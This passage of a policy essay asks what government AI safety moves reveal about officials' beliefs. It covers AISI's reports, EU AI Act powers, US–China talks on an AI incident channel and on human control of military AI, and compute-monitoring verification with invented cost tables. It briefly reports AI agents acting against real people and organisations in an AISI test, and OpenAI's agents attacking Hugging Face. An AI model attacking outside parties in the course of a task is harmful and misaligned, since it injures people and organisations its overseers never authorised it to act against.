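AISI's reports give better evidence of concern than CAISI's silence does, but publishing them is easier for Britain than it would be for the United States. Most of the models AISI criticises come from American companies, so a bad result hurts few British businesses. The reports also bring Britain influence over a technology in which it doesn't lead. AISI's early access to models gives British officials knowledge they couldn't get from domestic developers.

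Two of AISI's disclosures are evidence of sincerity. It published results that embarrassed Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it depends on developers' goodwill. It also disclosed that agents in its own test had acted against real people and organisations, which reflected badly on AISI. An institute that existed mainly for prestige would have had reason to withhold that.

But Britain has not made access compulsory, so AISI had no legal guarantee of it when the White House asked developers to let American testers go first. A government that feared these models could ban the sale of any model its testers hadn't examined. The lack of a ban is only weak evidence of complacency, because the government may doubt that a law would work. Britain is a small market with limited power over American companies, and a developer forced to give access might hand over the model without the non-public tools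 that AISI now receives.

The European Union's AI Act makes cooperation compulsory. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to send makers of general-purpose models binding requests for information and fine those that refuse or mislead it. If the information isn't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A developer's answer to a binding request reveals almost nothing about its beliefs because the answer is required by law, as is a Chinese company's registration of its algorithm.

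The requests are also weak evidence of what the Commission believes, because European legislators gave it these powers in 2024. An official who sends a routine questionnaire in 2026 is carrying out their decision. The Commission's discretionary choices are better evidence. Ordering its own evaluation of an American model, at the risk of a trade dispute with Washington, would show worry much more clearly than asking for paperwork. The Act also exempts AI that governments use only for military or national security purposes, so European governments can think commercial models need outside scrutiny without accepting any for their own most sensitive systems.

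The United States has resisted foreign scrutiny of its AI companies while testing their models at home. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that when Lutnick renamed the institute as CAISI, he told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In the same announcement, he told it to look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An official can consistently believe that these dangers are real and that foreign governments would use them as an excuse to hold American companies back.

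### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September 2026 to discuss trade and AI. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the two countries had held a first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

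After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report by InfoCom, noted that the announcement left open when the channel would start, which incidents would trigger it and what each side would have to reveal.

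On 10 November, Bessent said he expected that the United States and China would next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments had set the formal dialogue, a separate meeting, for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. Whether it took place is unconfirmed.

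Bessent told CNBC after the summit that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

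None of these American or Chinese accounts mentions inspection. When a reporter asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries on 16 November, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, did speak about AI governance. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China's statements around the talks therefore support joint governance, but neither country's statements show whether it would let another country check its data centres.

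### Why agreeing to talk reveals little

A government can join a dialogue without showing anyone a model, a data centre or a training record. A state had reason to admit arms inspectors if *r × D*, the part of the danger that the agreement would remove, was greater than *E*, the value of the secrets exposed. Now add *b*, for whatever else the state gains from agreeing. It accepts if

*b + (r × D) > E*

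For talks, *E* is close to zero, so even a small *b* is enough for a government to take part, even if it thinks the danger *D* is zero. Here *b* may have been large. The September package included recommendations for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to InfoCom, and the AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations. Either government might have agreed to discuss AI because it wanted the rest of the package.

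A promise to keep humans in military decisions is also easy to make, because a rival can't see whether a person approved an attack or just pressed a button after software chose the target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure.

The leaders' statements don't clearly show what they believe either. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both he and Xi wanted regulation. But in the same week, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

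The talks could still be useful, because a channel could prevent a panic if an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire thought that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence, but he doubted that the current relationship would allow much more than the September results.

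Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government can't warn a rival about an incident it hasn't heard about, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forcing companies to report would annoy them and create records that might leak, so a government that did it would give better evidence of concern than one that only agreed to a telephone line.

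American export policy is also better evidence of officials' beliefs than the talks are. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit opened. The restrictions include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. They reduce American companies' sales, so officials presumably think that a Chinese lead in AI would do serious harm. But officials could think so without worrying that an American model might escape its developers' control.

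### What AI inspectors would learn

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines what an agreement with real monitoring might require. In its example, the United States and China would have to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, and let a joint technical body monitor it. The agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, not limit how capable the models could become.

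Large data centres are hard to hide because they need thousands of advanced chips, cooling and a lot of electricity. But the same chips can run a chatbot, a medical study or a military programme. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. From this, the monitors could work out how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were, which sites did national security work and how a leading company trained its models.

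This is the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, complicated by AI's ability to draw conclusions from data that look harmless. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports from a site may reveal how often a company runs experiments, and records of broken chips may show how reliable a country's equipment is. An analyst could combine such data with satellite images, hiring notices and electricity use. A rival could also store the data and study them years later with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems might extract.

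Daley's main argument is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Its rival's politicians then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis helps monitors detect cheating but also helps them learn secrets, so better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach.

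Politicians also decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Someone who objects that some violations of an AI agreement could go undetected may likewise have found a real fault, or may want a respectable reason to block the agreement.

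### How safer inspection would change the inference

Daley proposes that designers aim for "filterability", meaning that monitors would receive only the answer to the agreed question and the inspected country could verify what they had collected, kept and passed on. A chip could, for example, use cryptography to certify how much work it has done without revealing what the work was. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory did something similar. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody knows whether filtering would work against a hostile state.

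If it did, a refusal would say more about beliefs. Ignore *b*, and suppose that three kinds of inspection have the following effects, in billions of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

| Inspection | Value of secrets exposed | Share of the danger removed | Danger above which a state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors inside data centres | 50 | 25% | 200 |
| Detailed chip records | 10 | 20% | 50 |
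| Filtered answers only | 1 | 10% | 10 |

A state that refuses to let inspectors into its data centres may still estimate the danger at up to $200 billion. If it also rejects a system that gives only filtered answers, its estimate should be below $10 billion, so an observer can rule out most of that range. This holds even though the filtered system removes less of the danger than inspection does. Accepting the filtered system, however, is weaker evidence of concern than accepting inspectors.

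However, filtering can't remove one reason for refusing. Daley notes that a country which expects a lasting advantage from being first gains from surprise, and even a perfectly filtered warning would take that away. Let *G* be the value it places on keeping its progress hidden, so that it accepts only if *r × D > E + G*. For the filtered system, with amounts again in billions of dollars:

| What the government believes about AI | *D* | *G* | *r × D* | *E + G* | Decision |
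|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not very important | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Refuses |
| Dangerous, and any lead will be brief | 100 | 5 | 10 | 6 | Accepts |
| Very dangerous, and the lead will be decisive | 400 | 100 | 40 | 101 | Refuses |

A government that considers AI unimportant and one that fears it greatly would both refuse filtered monitoring, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as spending on AI or restrictions on a rival's access to chips. American export controls would suggest that Washington thinks AI matters a great deal. But there are no reports that Washington or Beijing has turned down a specific offer of filtered monitoring, so there is no known refusal to interpret yet.

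A country that is ahead in AI may also accept limits because it fears a war. Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if rivals believed powerful AI would let it threaten their survival, since they might attack to prevent that. One option is what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes such a threat very difficult or impossible to carry out later. An American government might offer one to calm its rivals even if it thought its AI was entirely safe.

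Patell and Guest argue that this reassurance may be easier than it sounds, because a rival is probably unsure about several things at once. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get that advantage, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The combined chance is 10%. If the rival would attack only above 8%, the United States could prevent an attack by lowering the last figure from 40% to 30%, which brings the combined chance to 7.5%. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the last figure would have to fall below 8%. A modest American concession might therefore be enough to prevent a war, and it would be evidence of Washington's fear of war rather than of how much it feared AI.

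Daley suggests that governments, AI companies and chip makers test monitoring systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty, to find out what the systems detect and what information they leak. The first trials could be unofficial and use equipment that holds no secrets. A government that refused even this would have trouble blaming the risk of exposing secrets. It also couldn't easily cite the value of its lead, since a trial would reveal nothing about its progress.
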